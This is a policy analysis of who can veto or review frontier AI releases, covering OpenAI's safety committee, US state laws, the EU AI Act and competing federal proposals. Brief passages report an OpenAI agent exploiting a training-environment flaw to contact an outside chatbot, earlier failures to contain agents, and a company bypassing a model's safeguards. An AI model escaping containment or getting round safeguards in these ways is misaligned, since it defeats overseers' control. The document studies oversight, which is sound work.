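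A binding veto should be narrow in scope. The institute can act only on biological weapons, so it cannot use its power to settle a contract dispute. The remedy should be narrow too. The June order blocked every use of Fable 5, whose safeguards Amazon had bypassed, and every use of Mythos 5 as well. The eventual fix sends suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older model and leaves Fable 5 available for everything else. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build that fix, however, so an outsider may have to begin with a broad order and narrow it as soon as the developer has a better solution.

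**A stated standard.** Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure and high on the third, because it was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Regulators could borrow the categories but should set the thresholds for action themselves. The standard should also leave some room for judgement, because an outsider bound to an exact checklist no longer has a veto and will again miss whatever the checklist omits.

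**Written reasons.** Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order. With written reasons, the developer knows what to fix, an appeal panel has something to review, and a political motive is harder to hide. The outsider can keep dangerous details in a confidential version and publish a summary. In an emergency it can act first and explain afterward, which is why the clause allows 48 hours.

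**Time limits.** Suppose the institute thinks there is an even chance that the model's safeguard works. In the earlier figures, society gains 130 from release if it works and loses 100 if it doesn't, so approval yields an average gain of 15 and refusal yields nothing. Suppose also that these gains and losses accrue evenly over a year, and that testers can find out whether the safeguard works during a two-week suspension. The institute then approves the model only if the safeguard works, which raises society's average gain to 62.5. If nobody tests the model during those two weeks, the delay reduces the average gain from approval by about 0.6. A short suspension can therefore correct a possible mistake with little loss to society, but only if someone tests the model in that time.

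**Appeal.** Ordinary courts are too slow for a product that lasts only a few months. Legion Legaltech filed its suit 11 days into an 18-day ban, and Anthropic waited until August for a ruling on the Pentagon's label. A specialist panel could rule sooner. It should decide whether the evidence supports the institute's reasons and whether the institute followed the rules. If the panel could substitute its own view of the danger, it would hold the veto instead of the institute. The suspension has to stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise any developer could escape it by appealing.

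The 30 June terms lack nearly all of this. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing the controls and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### A veto that nobody uses

A developer that expects to be refused without a safeguard will install it before applying, so an institute with an effective veto may approve every application. Its refusal count would then be zero, the same as that of an institute that approves every application without reading it.

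Developers' actions before approval are better evidence. An inspector could compare the first version a company showed the institute with the one it released, and look for safeguards added after the institute's questions, delayed launches and withdrawn applications. The "many changes" to GPT-5.6 that Altman mentioned are evidence of this kind, but they are weak evidence without a dated list, because they may have concerned the safeguards, the choice of customers or work that OpenAI had already planned.

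When the institute can veto releases but not internal use, comparing the company's released and internal models can also help show whether the veto affects its safeguards. If the internal models have much weaker safeguards against the same danger, the veto is probably having an effect. If both are protected equally well, the veto is probably not the reason for the company's caution.

The most direct test is for an inspector, with the developer's help, to occasionally submit an application with a serious defect and see whether the institute notices. A reviewer that catches 70% of such defects would miss three in a row less than 3% of the time, so even three of these tests would be informative.

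A veto can also deter too much, even if it is never used. A developer that fears an arbitrary order may shelve a sound model or remove useful abilities without ever applying, and those losses will not appear in the institute's records. An inspector would have to ask the company which projects it dropped and check the answer against its internal plans, because a developer that dislikes the veto has a reason to exaggerate the losses.

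## What developers have offered

The US government could take Fable 5 off the market without Anthropic's consent. Developers have also voluntarily given outsiders some authority, and its value depends largely on whether the developers can take it back. They have made three kinds of offer.

- A company can make a promise in a policy that it is free to rewrite. Most offers are like this, including those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The White House accord is just as easy to abandon, since the administration announced no means of enforcing it.
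- A company can sign a contract or give an undertaking that someone else can enforce in court. OpenAI has given one to California.
- A company can support a law that would bind every developer. Outsiders gain nothing until the law passes, but after that no company can withdraw.

California's SB 53 makes company policies partly enforceable. A developer that breaks its published framework risks a penalty, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

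### OpenAI's safety committee

Most of OpenAI's procedure is internal, and senior management can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at a Critical threshold even during development, but OpenAI's own staff decide whether the model has reached that threshold.

At OpenAI, people from outside management hold power through the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, sets out the committee's powers. The attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of undertakings.

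Paragraph 11 gives the committee a binding veto over releases. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

Paragraph 9 is broader but vaguer. It provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security in developing and deploying models. The right is to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, so its limits depend partly on what the committee did then. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general but has not published it. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the public therefore can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

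Two other terms help the committee. When directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. This is good access compared with what outside advisers get, although the information a board sees is usually prepared by management.

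The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Kolter reported no pushback. This partly answers an objection from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company changed as a result.

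Whether the committee is an outside party is debatable. It meets the definition used here because management cannot dismiss its members. But in September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring terms require OpenAI to add, within a year, a second director who serves only the nonprofit, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California memorandum. With about a month left, OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

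Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff. Under the memorandum, the company must supply, free of charge, the staff and access to research that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit board's view prevails if the two disagree. The nonprofit could therefore end a staff shortage by asking the company for help, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board.

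The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for the committee because it happened during internal testing. The committee's approval right formally covers development, so it could probably have stopped the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

Neither attorney general gained the power to stop a release. California's attorney general can protect the committee's right to halt one but cannot require the committee to use that right.

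That protection is fairly strong. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over the agreement, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or any material weakening of its right to appoint the company's directors. A notice that lacks material facts does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. By comparison, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust rests on an unpublished agreement.

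The committee's own authority is the weak point. Paragraph 11 provides that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but it also requires advance notice of "any material changes" to that authority, without setting a number of days. If the nonprofit's board cut the committee's powers next year, California could argue that OpenAI had broken its commitment, and OpenAI could answer that it only had to give notice. A court would have to decide, and OpenAI could start selling a model long before the ruling.

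Delaware's terms are similar. Its attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The attorney general also described the committee as able to stop the release of a new product.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted stronger monitoring and more evidence of alignment before continuing. It restarted the largest run on 28 August. The decision to pause was OpenAI's own, and its announcement did not make the restart depend on anyone outside the company.

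OpenAI then described a more regular procedure in a November document. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

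Outside testers become involved only before the public release of the most capable models, so they miss the earlier decision to let staff use the model. OpenAI itself describes that step as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

Safety cases could eventually cover the period before either review. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. How they affect authority will depend on who can reject them. If only the company's staff can, a safety case will improve the reasoning behind a decision, but the company will still make the decision.

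OpenAI's other outsiders are advisers, including its four embedded assessors and a planned "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes as an advisory group. OpenAI also intends to involve external organisations as it revises its safeguards, but it has not offered them a vote on the result.

### Eight developers compared

The table shows the highest form of authority that each company has granted an outsider over four decisions. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust count as outsiders. "Unconfirmed" means that the company's current text may or may not give outsiders a role on that point.

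| Company | Threshold decision | Internal use | Release | Amending the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Notification: the trust must receive each risk report | Notification: risk reports can cover unreleased models | Binding veto in one case: the board and trust must approve a risk report if a marginal-risk argument "plays a major role" | Consultation: the board consults the trust |
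| OpenAI | Consultation: OpenAI "may" ask outside experts (Frontier Governance Framework, section 5) | Probably binding veto: the committee's approval right covers "model development and deployment" (memorandum, paragraph 9) | Binding veto: the committee can halt a release (memorandum, paragraph 11) | Notification: material updates go to the committee (Frontier Governance Framework, section 7.1) |
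| Google DeepMind | Consultation: outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Unconfirmed | Consultation: voluntary testing agreement with CAISI | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft and xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Consultation: voluntary testing agreements with CAISI | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, Amazon and G42 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The vetoes in the table belong to bodies within the companies' own structures. If directors and trustees don't count as outsiders, nothing in the table goes beyond consultation.

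OpenAI's committee can use its veto to halt a particular release for any safety reason. Anthropic's trust can refuse to approve a report, but only if the company relies heavily on one type of argument, and the models may already be on sale by then.

Some evidence suggests that the unconfirmed cells represent weak forms of authority. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists outside oversight among the features that many frameworks share, but describes it as an intention. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies at zero on evaluators' freedom to write their findings, including all six with unconfirmed cells. Some of those six have since published fuller frameworks, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on one.

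### Changing the framework

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that under the new version OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder also reports a condition that overall risk must not increase.

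Part of this change was relabeling, since the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new categories describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as an improvement, with "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. But the clause about rivals did loosen the policy, because it let another company's decision lower OpenAI's own standard. Outsiders who had relied on the old limit had no way to keep it in place.

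In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop further development at a Critical threshold, applies to models that only staff use, and provides for work with outside evaluators. The newer document mostly covers models released to customers and states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

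OpenAI says the new framework sets out the legal baseline, while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond it. This division is coherent, but it puts OpenAI's weaker promises in the legally enforceable document. The older document is not stronger on every point, however. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and planned to rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. The new framework restores manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

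The procedure for amending the new framework gives outsiders little time to object. Executives or senior staff propose a change, and the legal department oversees it. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update. Under the same rule, the company in the invented case could raise its biological-weapons threshold on a Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. Requiring the explanation 30 days before an amendment takes effect would place little burden on the company and let outsiders object beforehand.

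Amendments can also strengthen an outsider's position. Anthropic used one in April 2026 to give its trust a say over external reviewers and a right to regular briefings. The company could remove both with another amendment, after consulting the trust.

### A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also leave its framework unchanged and disagree with outsiders about what it means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving users or sabotaging research. The group argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

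OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

OpenAI wrote the clause, chose between its possible meanings and relied on its own advisers to apply it, though its reading may be what the drafters intended. An outside approver would have had to settle the meaning before release, but this dispute began after customers had the model. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53, but a court case is a slow way to find out what a safety policy means. OpenAI now has a separate framework for SB 53, so a future breach of the Preparedness Framework alone might not break that law.

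Outsiders have even had trouble finding out who applies the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A company can reorganise such a team without amending its framework or telling anyone outside first.

### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of these companies, covering nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

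| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | F |

The index concludes that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". It credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, and recommends that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its framework. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, so an outsider's proof that a model had crossed one would not trigger anything.

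The index recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. This would give more weight to the staff who study the risks, but it would not give outsiders any authority, because the group consists of OpenAI's own leaders.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some cited their competitors. Company policies are therefore an unreliable basis for an outsider's veto, since the companies can revise them.

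The grades have several limits. They use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's stage reviews, the embedded assessments and the White House accord. They leave out Microsoft, Amazon and G42. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or wide disagreement. The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Two of its indicators are whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised and whether it answered the institute's survey. Both count towards the grade for information sharing, but not towards the grades for frameworks or governance.

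The specific findings are more useful than the grades to someone designing an arrangement, because readers can check the findings but not the grades. For example, they can check whether a framework names the body that may halt a deployment.

### Why developers keep the final say

Anthropic mainly argues that it needs flexibility. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several departures from the text. Besides the late round of tests, it had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it considered better. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that each departure posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

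The replaced tests support this argument, because an outsider enforcing the exact text would have had to object to an improvement. The missing techniques count against it, because leaving them out can make a model look less capable than it is, and a company that wants to release the model has little reason to look for that mistake. A reasonable compromise would let the company replace a test at any time if an outsider agrees that the new one is at least as strict.

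OpenAI's legal framework describes a threshold decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but a model that passes them does not necessarily have it, so someone has to weigh test scores against expert opinion and other evidence. The people who built the model are likely to know that evidence best. This is again the problem of real authority, which embedded assessors reduce.

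Another reason to leave decisions with the developer is that no outside committee could meet and vote as fast as the developer can act. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents used a flaw in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

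But a developer could still halt its own model under any form of outside authority described here, including a veto. Anthropic's policy already states that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The need for speed is a reason to let developers stop without outside approval, but a much weaker reason to let them continue without it. After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, which would have given an outsider more than a week to review the plan for restarting.

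Competition is the most serious reason against granting a veto. A veto that one company grants binds only that company. If an outsider stops its model while a rival releases a similar one, the company loses customers and the public may be little safer. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all supported the option of a pause, provided other leading developers stop too.

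A law would remove this objection among the companies it covered. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. It also supports four California bills, including SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. But a company gives up little by supporting a bill that hasn't passed, and the index found that the public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation. Even a company that sincerely supports mandatory assessments may oppose giving the assessor a veto.

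Developers could accept an outside veto without waiting for legislation. A company willing to accept one if its rivals did could sign a contract now that takes effect once named competitors sign the same terms, if competition law allows it. The company would give up little if the others refused, and signing would show which companies were keeping the contract from taking effect.

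## Where laws and published proposals place outside authority

A law can bind every developer, unlike a company's own policy. Yet the three US states with laws on frontier AI all let the developer decide whether to release a model. The European Union's law lets officials take a model off the market but doesn't require their approval before release. Proposals for a US federal law range from a compulsory test whose result the developer may reject to a ban on building the most powerful systems. In most of these texts, the outsider's power depends on the wording of a few phrases.

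### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" matters such as capability thresholds and safeguards, so the company decides the content. In the invented case, a company could set its biological threshold higher than any model could reach and still have described its approach.

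The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment "before, or concurrently with" release, so the biosecurity institute might first read about the volunteer trial on launch day. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies. The section doesn't let the office object. SB 53 is therefore a notification law, with penalties for companies that break their own frameworks or mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). For the smallest company covered, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

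California deliberately chose disclosure. In SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California Legislature conceded that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The best argument for stopping at disclosure comes from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that calls for stronger rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Disclosure would supply the evidence for better rules later.

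New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 in a much weaker form than the one Governor Kathy Hochul first signed in December 2025. The original barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and required an annual independent audit. Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions, Cooley reports. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original ban would have let a court apply a standard that the company had not written, though it would not have given anyone outside the company the power to decide on a release beforehand.

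The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will be better informed than its California counterpart but cannot refuse a release. As under a licensing law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not mention safety. The office receives these filings and can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

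Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo third-party audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first US law to do so. Developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start in 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports each year on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, but it doesn't have to adopt the recommendations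 or respond to them. This is compulsory consultation about compliance. As with any compliance review, a developer could pass by following its own procedure and still release a dangerous model. State officials might also miss the problem, because the act entitles them only to a copy "with redactions".

Under all three laws, a company can release a model without waiting for an official's answer. The laws may not have passed otherwise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, defends the limits on the ground that federal experts are better placed to run highly technical reviews, since they have classified systems and more resources. That is a good reason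 for states not to run their own tests, but it doesn't explain why a state should let a company release a model that qualified testers have found unsafe.

### The European Union's powers after release

The European Commission has the strongest power in a law written for AI. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the *EU AI Act*'s rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Because the Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, it has, in effect, a binding veto that it can use after release. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the fine could be up to $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for one violation.

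The Commission can demand safeguards only if its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition of its own and requires only that the Commission find the measure "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

The office intends to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can then request documents, obtain access to the model and require corrective measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes another option, borrowed from competition law, in which a developer offers commitments and the Commission makes them legally binding. This gradual approach suits a dispute over paperwork or a safeguard that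 needs work, but it suits the invented case badly because the model could give someone a plan for a pathogen while the dialogue continued.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills the gap before release. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time the model goes on the market. The report alone counts as notification, but it matters more than the same notice in California because the AI Office can order a recall. Neither the code nor Article 93 requires the office's approval before release.

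### Two developers' plans for a federal law

OpenAI and Anthropic published their proposals eight days apart in June 2026, and they disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, which makes this a comply-or-explain arrangement. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint doesn't specify who would decide that it had. It also sets no deadline for the developer's response, so a company might release a model before responding.

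OpenAI's main reason for withholding a veto is that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise, not "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants developers to be able to release incremental improvements without waiting for a full review each time. The Fable order somewhat supports the first reason, since a single department acted on evidence it never published.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) accepts that avoiding a single censor is a legitimate aim. But Khan argues that the blueprint removes the only hard stop, and that neither disclosure nor later liability can undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse because the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, a small change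 to the text that would greatly shift the balance of power.

In his essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants mandatory testing by a qualified third party, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards. This power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism. He argues that Claude Mythos Preview proved the danger is real, so disclosure alone is no longer enough.

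The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic published with the essay is more tentative. It offers the blocking power as a set of options and suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version. A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- A required risk report, system card or independent evaluation is missing.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
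- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could guard against overreach by requiring the agency to go to court for any remedy. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk, a restriction called "cabined discretion". The agency would then work from a fixed list, much as it would under conditional sign-off. Without that restriction, it would come close to holding a veto.

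The framework is also better at reversing releases than at blocking them. The system card is due when the company deploys the model, and the independent evaluator reviews the company's most recent risk report, which could be almost six months old. None of these provisions clearly requires the company to have an outsider examine a new model before releasing it, although Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies that they should.

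### The two plans applied to the invented case

Suppose Congress enacts OpenAI's plan and gives CAISI 30 days. The company submits its model six weeks before launch. CAISI runs its own trial, concludes that the model gives significant help with a pathogen, and recommends the safeguard that costs 70. The company publishes that finding, replies that its experts read the evidence differently, and launches on schedule. Using the earlier figures, the company would do this whenever openly refusing the recommendation costs it less than 10.

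If the company would lose more than 10 by refusing advice, it follows any advice it gets. But it can submit the model without the safeguard and add it only if CAISI asks in time. The same tactic benefited the company under conditional sign-off when silence counted as approval. Another part of OpenAI's plan might make this tactic less attractive, because federal agencies could not use models that nobody had evaluated. A company hoping to sell to the government would have a reason to help CAISI finish its evaluation, unless "without penalty" also exempts the company from that rule.

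Now suppose Congress enacts Anthropic's plan, with remedies available only through a court, and the biosecurity institute is the company's evaluator. The institute has reviewed the latest risk report, which predates the volunteer trial. The company launches on schedule and publishes a system card concluding that its model is below the threshold. The institute then examines the model and finds a significant risk of catastrophe. The company can't defend itself by pointing to the higher threshold in its own framework, because the statute now sets the standard.

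As with notification to a powerful agency, the company will install the safeguard in advance if it thinks the chance of losing the model soon after launch exceeds 25%. But it loses the model only if the institute finds the danger, the agency sues and the court agrees. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous one has succeeded, the combined chance is about 34% and the company installs the safeguard. At 60% each, the chance is about 22% and it doesn't. A ban that also covered the company's next model could cost it far more, in which case a lower chance would be enough to make it install the safeguard.

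Under OpenAI's plan, a developer is free to proceed if the evaluation is late, whereas under Anthropic's, a missing evaluation is a violation, and so is one for which the evaluator had too little time. A company that sent the institute a large volume of raw logs just before a holiday would therefore create grounds for action against itself.

Anthropic's plan has a different weakness if lawmakers adopt cabined discretion. Suppose a developer hires a more lenient evaluator, who finds no significant risk, while the government's own biologists are alarmed. The agency could not act on its biologists' view without showing that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time. Anthropic recognises the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. Under cabined discretion,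 random assignment would have to be mandatory, because otherwise the developer could choose the evaluator whose finding determines whether the agency can act.

Anthropic's plan is clearly stronger against a danger that builds slowly. OpenAI's has an advantage against one that could do its damage in the first week, because an outsider must examine the model before launch, although that outsider can't stop it. Lawmakers could combine OpenAI's compulsory pre-release test with Anthropic's remedies, so that a finding of significant risk would postpone the launch.

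The plans also differ over state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. Khan warns that Congress could override those laws quickly, while CAISI would need years to develop its methods, which could leave a period with neither state laws nor developed federal methods. Anthropic would let Congress override state law only with federal rules at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's proposal, and only on the functions that Congress takes over.

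### An industry regulator and an international forum

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a third plan in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares his proposed body to FINRA, the organisation that US securities firms fund to regulate themselves under federal supervision. Developers would fund the body and voluntarily submit models to it before release. Meeting its standards could later become mandatory for selling a model.

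Reviewers would start with consultation and might end with conditional sign-off. This would let them gain experience, and make their early mistakes, before anyone had to obey them. An industry-funded body could also pay salaries that a government agency can't. But developers would fund the body that reviews them. The plan also depends on someone eventually making the reviews compulsory, and the companies would have little reason to hurry that change.

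Besides OpenAI's domestic plan, Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum. In a Financial Times passage quoted by Lehane, Altman says it would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios likens it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The promise of access to advanced models might persuade foreign developers, whom a national law can't bind, to accept common rules.

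That leverage works mainly on those who need someone else's models. A leading American developer already has its own, so the forum could constrain it only by closing markets to it, which governments would have to agree to enforce. As described, the forum would have conditional sign-off over access, but it is unclear whether it could delay a particular release in the United States.

### Bills in Congress and plans from outside the industry

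None of the federal bills described here is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that it hasn't passed by then.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models could not deploy them without taking part and supplying the information the department asked for. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, more than a company could treat as a small fee, as it might treat a state fine. A company that cooperated fully could still release its model even if it did badly in the tests. The sponsors did not require a pass because, they say, Congress needs evidence from real tests before it settles on a permanent system. On the scale used here,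 the bill is a form of notification with a very strong duty to disclose.

Two proposals from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, provide for independent verification organisations, private auditors that the government would license and developers would pay. The representatives released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to an *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, explains the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

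This veto is binding but narrow. The verifier can only warn of a danger, and the secretary is allowed but not required to stop the model. Private verifiers could keep pace with developers better than a government agency, and might be harder for a White House to manipulate. However, Sexton notes that the final order comes from a political appointee and that verifiers who depend on developers' fees could end up approving whatever developers submit. Neither text requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. In the invented case, the institute could call the trial result worrying but not "imminent", and the launch would go ahead.

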